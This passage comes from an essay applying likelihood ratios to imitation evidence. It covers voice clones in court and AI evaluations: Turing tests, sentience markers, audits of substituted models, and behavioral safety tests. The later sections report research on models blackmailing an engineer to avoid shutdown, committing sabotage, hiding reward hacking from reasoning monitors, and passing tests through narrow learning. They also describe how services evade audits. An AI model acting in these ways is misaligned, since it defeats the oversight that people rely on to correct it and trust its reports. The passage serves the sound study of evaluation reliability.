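Records like these can make the total evidence stronger than resemblance alone can. Suppose the school call came from the suspect's own mobile phone, and that the chance of this is 50% if he made the call and 0.5% if his colleague did. That gives an LR of 100 against the colleague's clone. The voice evidence had an LR of only 2 for the same propositions, and multiplying the two LRs gives 200. The multiplication is reasonable here because making a better clone doesn't help the colleague get the phone. If the alleged forger were a housemate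 who could easily pick up the phone, the telephone evidence would be very weak.

Searching computers and online accounts can produce evidence in favor of the person a recording implicates. In 2024, a recording spread through Baltimore County, Maryland, in which a high school principal seemed to make racist remarks. Police charged the school's athletic director with faking it, partly because records linked him to the email account that had sent it. The athletic director later accepted a conviction for disrupting the school, without admitting guilt.

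A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. If it would find traces of cloning in 60% of cases where the colleague was responsible, finding none has an LR of 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, against his involvement. The LR would be lower still if the forger could have used a borrowed laptop.

### Signed recordings

A recording can also carry a signed record of what made it and how people edited it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for these records. A camera or program that follows the standard signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone changes the file or the record without the secret key.

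It is easier for a forger to get a genuine device to sign something false than to steal its key. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got the camera to sign an image it had not taken. A voice recorder with a signing key would also sign a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker. The signature would correctly identify the recorder and the time, but it wouldn't show whether a person was speaking.

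A missing signature is very weak evidence of forgery. Ordinary telephone calls don't carry signatures, and many websites remove them from uploaded files. If 1% of genuine recordings had a valid signature and no fakes did, the absence of one would have an LR of 0.99, very close to the neutral value of 1.

### Asking the caller to do something

During a call, the person who answers can challenge the caller. She might ask him to repeat a random phrase, whistle, or give a password they agreed on earlier. The aim is to demand something the forger could not have prepared.

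Different challenges stop different forgers. Someone with a finished recording has one chance in a million of matching a random six-digit number, but someone using live voice conversion can read the number aloud and let the program change the voice. Asking the speaker to whistle or whisper may defeat the program until it is updated to handle those sounds. A shared password doesn't depend on how the voice sounds, so the forger would have to learn it. A personal question works the same way, though a colleague may know the answer. A forger can sometimes also relay the challenge to the real person on another line and get him to respond.

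Genuine callers can also fail challenges, since a frightened relative may forget the password and a man with a cold may be unable to whistle. If 90% of genuine callers and 5% of forgers would give the right password, a correct answer has an LR of 18 in favour of a genuine caller, and a wrong or missing answer has an LR of 9.5 in favour of a forger. A family that treats every failure as proof of fraud will eventually hang up on a genuine caller who needs help.

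In the school case, nobody challenged the caller, and an examiner can't do so two weeks later. Asking the suspect to repeat the threat in the laboratory isn't a substitute, because he has good reason to say it differently. Challenges suit banks and families, which can agree on them in advance with people who want to be recognized.

### Secret tests and published ones

A laboratory might try to protect a test by keeping it secret. Suppose it has found a measurement of breathing that 95% of genuine recordings and 20% of clones pass. A pass has an LR of 4.75. A forger who learns about the measurement and can carry it out can make ten clones and send one that passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one passes 89% of the time, and the LR of a pass falls to 1.06.

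A laboratory can rarely keep a secret like this through a trial. In American federal cases, the prosecution must, on request, give the defendant a complete statement of its experts' opinions and the reasons for them. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court went further and gave a defendant access to the source code of DNA analysis software, under an order that restricted who could see it. Under such an order, the defense can look for errors without every forger learning how the test works. This also helps the laboratory, because a method that no outsider has examined is hard to defend.

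Disclosure comes too late to help the caller in the current case, but it can help forgers in later ones. A laboratory can limit this by measuring many features and keeping some in reserve, so that a forger who has read one report doesn't know everything the next examiner will check.

A check that relies on a secret key stays useful longer than one that relies on a secret method. A company that makes cloning software can add a watermark, a faint pattern in the sound that only someone with the key can find reliably. It can then publish the method and keep the key secret. Finding the pattern would be strong evidence that the program made the recording, as long as nobody could copy the pattern into a genuine one. Not finding it shows much less, because the forger may have used another program or damaged the pattern. *From Scores to Evidence* sensibly records the result of its own keyed test as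 unavailable if the key or the mark is missing, and doesn't count it in favor of either side.

### What American courts require

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. A witness can meet this standard by identifying the voice if she has ever heard the speaker in circumstances that connect the voice with him. A detective who interviewed the suspect for forty minutes would qualify.

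The rule dates from a time when a voice that sounded familiar almost always belonged to the familiar person. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners usually mistook a clone for the real speaker, so testimony identifying a voice can be admissible and still carry almost no weight against a claim of cloning. A judge who admits a recording decides only that the jury may hear it, and the other side can still argue that it is fake.

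A committee that advises the federal courts has worked on two rule changes. Proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, such as a printout from a detector, to the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027.

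The other draft, Rule 901(c), deals with suspected fabrication. A party claiming that an item is an AI fake would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely genuine than not. In 2025 the committee kept this draft in reserve without publishing it for comment, so the existing Rule 901 still governs such disputes.

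The draft's first step would discourage empty claims, but it could be hard on a suspect who really is the victim of a clone. He may have no access to the colleague's computer and no money for an expert. A court could reduce the problem by accepting modest evidence at this stage, such as proof that the colleague had recordings of him and a reason to use them. The second step would set a higher standard than the present rule, which requires only that a reasonable jury could find the evidence genuine.

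### A clone in New Hampshire and a call in Delhi

In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission had separately fined him six million dollars. At trial, he argued that the primary had not been a real election, because the national party had refused to recognize it. Nobody disputed that the voice was synthetic, so although the case is informative about election law and tracing calls, it didn't test how well a jury can tell a cloned voice from a real one.

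That question arose in a case in India. Thapliyal's *AI-Generated Voice Claim* (2026) reported in September that the Delhi High Court had ordered the Central Forensic Science Laboratory to examine an alleged extortion call that a real estate company, BPTP Limited, had submitted. The man allegedly heard on it had said that it could be an AI-generated clone of his voice, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC orders CBIs CFSL to examine disputed audio in BPTP case* (2026). The order doesn't decide whether the call is genuine.

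To address the man's claim, the laboratory will need clones for comparison, as in the school case, and the records of the call.

### Genuine recordings that people call fake

Good clones also make it easier for people to deny things they really said on a recording. Writers on the subject call this the liar's dividend. In 2023, in a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to admit that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine, arguing that he is a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge found the argument deeply troubling because it would let any famous person disown his own words.

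The claim "that's a clone" is weak evidence on its own, because it is easy to make. If every innocent victim of cloning makes the claim, and so do half of the guilty speakers, hearing it doubles the odds of a clone, but if all the guilty speakers learn to make it, the odds don't change. A court therefore needs some other reason to give cloning much weight, such as a colleague with a motive or a call from an unfamiliar number.

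Detectors can make the problem worse if courts treat a flag as proof that a recording is a clone. Suppose defendants dispute 10,000 recordings, of which 100 are clones, and a detector performs as ARCAS did on social media clips. It would flag about 79 of the clones and about 420 of the genuine recordings. A court that excluded every flagged recording would throw out more than five genuine ones for each clone. Still, a flag raises the probability that a recording is a clone from 1% to about 16%, which is a good reason to get the telephone records and examine the recording more closely.

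## AI evaluations that compare outputs with references

People who evaluate AI systems also compare samples with references, such as a program's answers with an expert's, its conversation with a person's, or its conduct in a test with the conduct its developer wants. Whether an imitator can spoil the comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

### Resemblance as a goal and as a sign

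A company that needs its manual in German wants text as good as a professional translator's. If a program produces such text, the company has what it needs, even though the program learned by imitating translators, because a perfect imitation of a good translation is also a good translation.

A company that orders a translation wants the text itself. If a student hands in the same text at a German exam, the examiner uses it as evidence of whether the student can translate, and a text copied from a program doesn't show that. An evaluator can distinguish the two situations by asking whether she would still be satisfied after learning that the item was an imitation, as the company would be and the examiner would not.

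Similarity scores can fail even when quality is the goal. A program that grades translations by counting the words they share with a reference would mark down a good translation that used synonyms and might pass one that dropped the "not" from "do not open". These errors call for a better measure of quality, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

In the four cases below, evaluators use resemblance as a sign of something they can't see directly.

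| Case | What the evaluator hopes is true | The imitation proposition | Reference | Possible source of the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | A person wrote these messages | A program wrote them to pass as a person | Human conversation | Whoever writes the program's instructions |
| Markers of sentience | The system has feelings | It reproduces behavior it learned from human text | Humans and other animals | Training |
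| Model identity | The service runs the advertised model | It runs a cheaper one | Outputs of the genuine model | The company selling the service |
| Values | The model behaves well in general | It behaves well only in situations like the test | The conduct its developer wants | Training |

### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and then decides which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Interrogators saw both conversations side by side for up to five minutes. In some games the program had only a plain instruction to pass as human, and in others it also had the detailed persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes short replies with some slang, and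 doesn't know much about the world.

| Program | Share of games in which interrogators took it for the person | LR of the verdict "human", person against program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1, plain instruction | 38% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.5, plain instruction | 36% | 1.8 |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 3.3 |

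The last column follows from the design, in which every game had one person and one program. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona 73% of the time, so they chose the person 27% of the time. The LR is 0.27 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.4, so a verdict of "human" was evidence that the one chosen was the program. The result for ELIZA confirms that interrogators weren't just guessing.

Changing only GPT-4.5's instructions, from a plain prompt to one with a persona, lowered its likelihood ratio from 1.8 to 0.4. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona and the two models because they did best in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models, much as a forger keeps his best imitation. If they had tested only the plain prompt, they would have found that interrogators usually spotted GPT-4.5.

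The likelihood ratio also depends on who asks the questions. Llama 3.1 with the persona won 65% of its games against online workers but only 45% against students, who could ask about campus life. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a stock phrase for making a chatbot ignore its instructions, but few did so, and most made small talk. Not knowing something was one of the better signs of a real person, but the persona already included such ignorance.

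Two years earlier, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real people did so in 66%. A verdict of "human" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favor of a person. Interrogators judged one witness at a time, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from the later test, but in both tests a short chat was weak evidence that someone was human.

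The results are harder to interpret as an answer to Turing's own question of whether machines are intelligent. GPT-4.5 is the same network with either set of instructions, so its intelligence can't explain why its success rate doubled. Jones and Bergen argue that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is competing with. But they accept that the game tests humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence.

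Humanlikeness may itself be the goal for a company that wants a chatbot to stand in for a person in short conversations, and the 73% measures it directly. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics can give it problems and check its proofs, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what the model was imitating when it wrote it.

### Markers of sentience

Sentience is the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. Nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, so researchers look for markers, which are observable behavioral and physiological properties. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch explain this approach in an essay that YFile (2023) excerpts. No single marker is decisive, but many together can make a strong case for sentience.

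One marker is a willingness to weigh pain against something of value. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks of varying strength and noted when the crabs abandoned their shells. If a crab weighs the pain against the value of its shell, a simple reflex is a poor explanation for its behavior.

A marker of feeling is stronger evidence the less often a creature without feelings would show it. For the crab, that probability is fairly low, because crabs can't learn from written descriptions of how creatures in pain behave. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about pain, so it could easily show the marker without feeling anything.

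Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. A sentience researcher says in Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* that a system might show all the markers because it is sentient, or because it has learned how to persuade us. Even a system without feelings might achieve many objectives more easily if users believed it was sentient, according to a passage of the essay that LSE (2023) quotes. One example is a companion app that earns more when its users keep talking. But the problem can arise without such an incentive, because training a model to continue human text is enough to make it write about feelings as people do.

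Birch and his colleagues then adapted the trade-off test for language models, partly to avoid relying on the models' self-reports. The models could score points, but some choices were described as causing pain or pleasure. TechSpot reports that most models gave up high scores once the described pain or pleasure passed a certain level. The researchers cautioned that a system without feelings could recognize the expected response and produce it.

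An AI system that gives up points to avoid stated pain may not be sentient, because even a very simple program could do the same. A programmer could write one line of code that gives up points whenever the stated pain exceeds seven out of ten, and nobody would think that the program suffered. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of sentient systems and 80% of trained imitators would make this trade-off. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.1. If 90% of sentient crabs and just 10% of crabs without feelings would make it, the ratio for crabs would be 9.

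Validation can't replace these invented figures with measured ones. A voice laboratory tests its system on speakers whose identities it knows. Researchers can measure how often simple programs show a marker, but not how often sentient systems do, because there is no AI system they agree is sentient.

The gaming problem makes this kind of evidence weak both for and against feelings in AI systems, but it doesn't show that they lack feelings. A developer can train a model to claim or deny having feelings, so its denials are no more informative than its claims.

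*Beyond Computational Functionalism*, by Palminteri and Wu, proposes that we attribute consciousness to a system if doing so helps to explain and predict its behavior. The gaming problem still applies, and this approach requires the same comparison, because attributing consciousness to a model helps only if it predicts something that the explanation "the model learned this from human text" doesn't. Closer to Truth asks whether sophisticated behavior should make us revise our theories of consciousness. It could, but only if the behavior would be surprising in an unconscious system.

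In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan asks whether it makes sense to speak of consciousness in systems that role-play human behavior. He draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy to avoid sharply separating the inner mind from outward behavior. If there is no separate inner fact, behavior can't be a sign of one, and the likelihood ratio has nothing to measure. That would remove the gaming problem, but people would still have to decide how to treat such systems.

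Users may mistake the imitation for proof. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* suggests training users, having models step out of character, and encouraging people to think of models as playing roles. The author doubts these measures would be enough if the problem is as serious as Birch fears. Evidence from inside the network might eventually help more, since it would depend less on what the model has learned to say. But researchers would first need a theory of which internal processes produce feelings.

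### Which model is the service running?

Many companies sell access to language models they run on their own computers. A customer who pays for a large model sees only the answers, so the company could save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized one, whose internal numbers are rounded to save memory. Unlike with sentience, the customer can often get outputs known to come from the genuine model and compare them.

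Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each. Two answers count as similar if they have the same token (a word or part of a word) at many positions. The test then calculates:

distance = average similarity among the trusted answers + average similarity among the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

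A model rarely writes the same answer twice, so an auditor checking whether two groups of answers come from the same model compares the groups as a whole. The auditor calculates the average number of positions at which two answers agree, within each group and between the groups. The distance is the sum of the two within-group averages minus twice the between-group average. If both groups come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to 0. If answers agree at an average of 14 positions within each group but only 12 between the groups, the distance is 14 + 14 − 24, or 4. To find out whether chance could explain that distance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the groups and recalculates it.

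Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, and set the false alarm rate at 5%. The test's median power (the share of altered models it detects) was 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. At those rates, an alarm has a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 15 in favor of an altered model, and a pass has an LR of 0.95 ÷ 0.226, or 4.2, in favor of the genuine one.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 services from nine companies that offered versions of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had released, and some differed about as much as a completely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One author, Percy Liang, had co-founded a company whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

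An alarm isn't proof of cheating, since a faulty setting can also change the answers. The difference may also not matter to every customer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and a quantized version answered 77.8%. The cheaper quantized version is nearly as good for someone who wants only correct answers to questions like these, but a scientist who has to report which model produced her data needs the model she asked for.

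The simulations used only altered models that nobody had adjusted to pass the test, so these models correspond to the natural different-speaker pairs in a voice validation. Cai and colleagues considered companies that try to avoid detection. Such a company might use the cheaper model for only some requests, or recognize likely test questions and send those to the genuine model.

The first method greatly weakened the statistical test. When a quantized model answered 20% of the requests, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than for an honest service, so a pass had an LR of 1. But the company must still run the genuine model for the other 80%, so it gets at most a fifth of the possible savings. The mixture also differs from the genuine model only a fifth as much as the cheaper model does, so an auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. That may be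 affordable, since an audit costs less than a dollar.

The second method has no such limit, because a company that recognizes every test question can use the cheaper model for everything else, and more test questions won't reveal it. Auditors can instead test with prompts that look like their ordinary work, which the method of Gao and colleagues allows.

Other text-based checks did worse. Classifiers that can usually tell different models apart were right only about 50% of the time when Cai and colleagues used them to distinguish a model from its quantized version. Asking a model its name revealed at most its family, and a company can easily change the answer by adding an instruction.

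The probabilities a model assigns to each token are better evidence than the text alone, but they vary slightly with hardware and software, many services don't reveal them, and an auditor needs a copy of the model to check them. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes between checking whether answers are typical of a model, as tests like the one by Gao and colleagues do, and checking whether the model would have produced a particular answer. An auditor can do the second check if she knows the seed, which is the starting value for the computer-generated random numbers that partly determine the model's words. A cheaper model that merely writes in a similar way would have much more trouble passing this check.

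*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses services that pass requests on to other companies' models. It tests whether the advertised model is running, and uses reference data on 16 models to infer which other model is answering and what share of the requests that model handles. Identifying a specific alternative helps here, as naming the suspect's brother did in the voice example, because it gives the auditor something definite to compare.

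Cai and colleagues consider the most robust option to be special hardware called a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program and model it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output by less than 3%. The evidence comes from a record of what ran, like a chain of custody, so the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company providing the service. This works only if that company agrees to use the hardware, which a dishonest company may not do.

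### Good behavior on tests

Developers also test how models behave when given the chance to do something harmful. In one set of fictional scenarios, a model working for a company learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail him. If the model doesn't blackmail him, it may have good values, meaning that it would behave well across many kinds of situation, or it may have learned only how to respond to scenarios like this one.

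The main experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. It misbehaved in 22% of trials on scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such data to about 1%.

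Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in automated audits that the training hadn't targeted. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much less common overall.

In a different training set, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them careful advice. The model had no decision of its own to make, so these conversations looked little like the test. Training on these conversations improved the test score as much as the direct training had, with about 1/28 as much data, and also improved results on a broader assessment.

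Direct training can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose that a model with good values misbehaves in 1% of scenarios and a model without them misbehaves in 22%. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of no misbehavior in 20 scenarios is 82% for the first model and 0.7% for the second, so a clean record has an LR of about 118. After direct training, the second model also misbehaves in 1% of scenarios, and the same record has an LR of 1.

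Production models followed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that identical behavioral training can also lead to different values. They first trained two models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave both the same examples of good behavior. Knowing the examples a model learned from therefore isn't enough to predict what it will do elsewhere.

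A developer may also check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is evidence that the model didn't take one, but this evidence is weaker the more often models take shortcuts without mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

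At the start of training, reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut had a likelihood ratio of at most 8.9 (1 ÷ 0.112) in favor of honest work, even if honest work never mentions one. By the end, the maximum was 2.7. This was one small run, not part of any model that Google released. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

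### Reasons to trust behavioral tests

Most models aren't trying to deceive anyone, and their behavior is improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A model that has never trained on anything resembling a test is like an ordinary speaker who has no reason to sound like the suspect, so its good behavior is strong evidence.

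But a model can imitate good values without trying to deceive anyone. The model that Kutasov and colleagues trained on the test scenarios had no plan to fool them, but it learned something narrower than they wanted. If such narrow learning makes up 10% of the alternatives to good values, the LR of the clean record falls from 118 to about 9 under the three-way formula used for voice clones. A developer can justify assuming a smaller share by documenting what the model trained on.

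Training on a test can also produce the real trait, much as a person who practices patience may become patient. Training on the advice conversations, for example, improved behavior well beyond the situations they contained. Evaluators therefore shouldn't dismiss a result just because the developer trained for it, but should check whether the improvement extends to situations unlike the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers work out whether and why a model improved.

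Finally, researchers can build models with a known fault and count how many pass. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks. It learned to cheat and, less predictably, attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. After standard safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. A pass on those chat tests therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for distinguishing a well-behaved model from one like this. The researchers could establish this because they knew about the fault in advance.

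Models that researchers make faulty on purpose have the same limitation as voice clones from a single program, because their faults may be easier or harder to detect than ones that arise by accident. The number of faulty models tested also matters, as the number of cloned speakers does. Even if good models always pass and none of 20 faulty ones do, the evidence supports a likelihood ratio of only about 7.

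### A reporting practice for evaluations

A report on an evaluation should begin by stating the imitation proposition. Readers who see only "The model passed 200 of 200 scenarios" have to choose the alternative themselves, and many will think of a model that nobody trained for the test. The report should also include the alternative of a model that learned only to handle scenarios like these, and give the strength of the evidence against each alternative separately.

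Validation should include imitators optimized for the test, just as a voice laboratory needs voice clones. For a Turing test, this means searching for the best prompt and reporting how many prompts the researchers tried. A check of model identity should include services that use a cheaper model for only some requests. A test of values should include models that have known faults but have been trained to pass the test.

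Developers should also keep some checks out of both training and the choice between models. Suppose a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing a separate audit, and a developer trains ten faulty candidates, intending to release one that passes. If the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Kutasov and colleagues recommend trying out solutions until they improve results on a held-out test. This is much better than training on the test, but each round of choosing makes the test less informative. Developers could reserve one audit for the final model and run it only once.

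In an invented example of such a report, a model passes all 200 scenarios. The evaluators built 12 faulty models and trained them on similar scenarios, and nine of them also passed, so a pass has a likelihood ratio (LR) of at most 1.3 against narrow learning. The model also passes an audit that played no part in its training or selection, and only two of the 12 faulty models do. That result has an LR of up to 6, but with so few faulty models, their true pass rate could be as high as 48%, which would reduce the LR to about 2. The evidence is mildly favorable, and testing more faulty models would improve it.

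The report should also state where the result applies, including the model version, its instructions, the kinds of task and the date. Anthropic (2025) does part of this in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which sets out conditions under which its findings would cover a later model and concludes that Claude Opus 4.1 meets them. Kutasov and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail tests and similar scenarios doesn't guarantee safety in every situation. Within months, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) supported this caution, using new scenarios to document four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.
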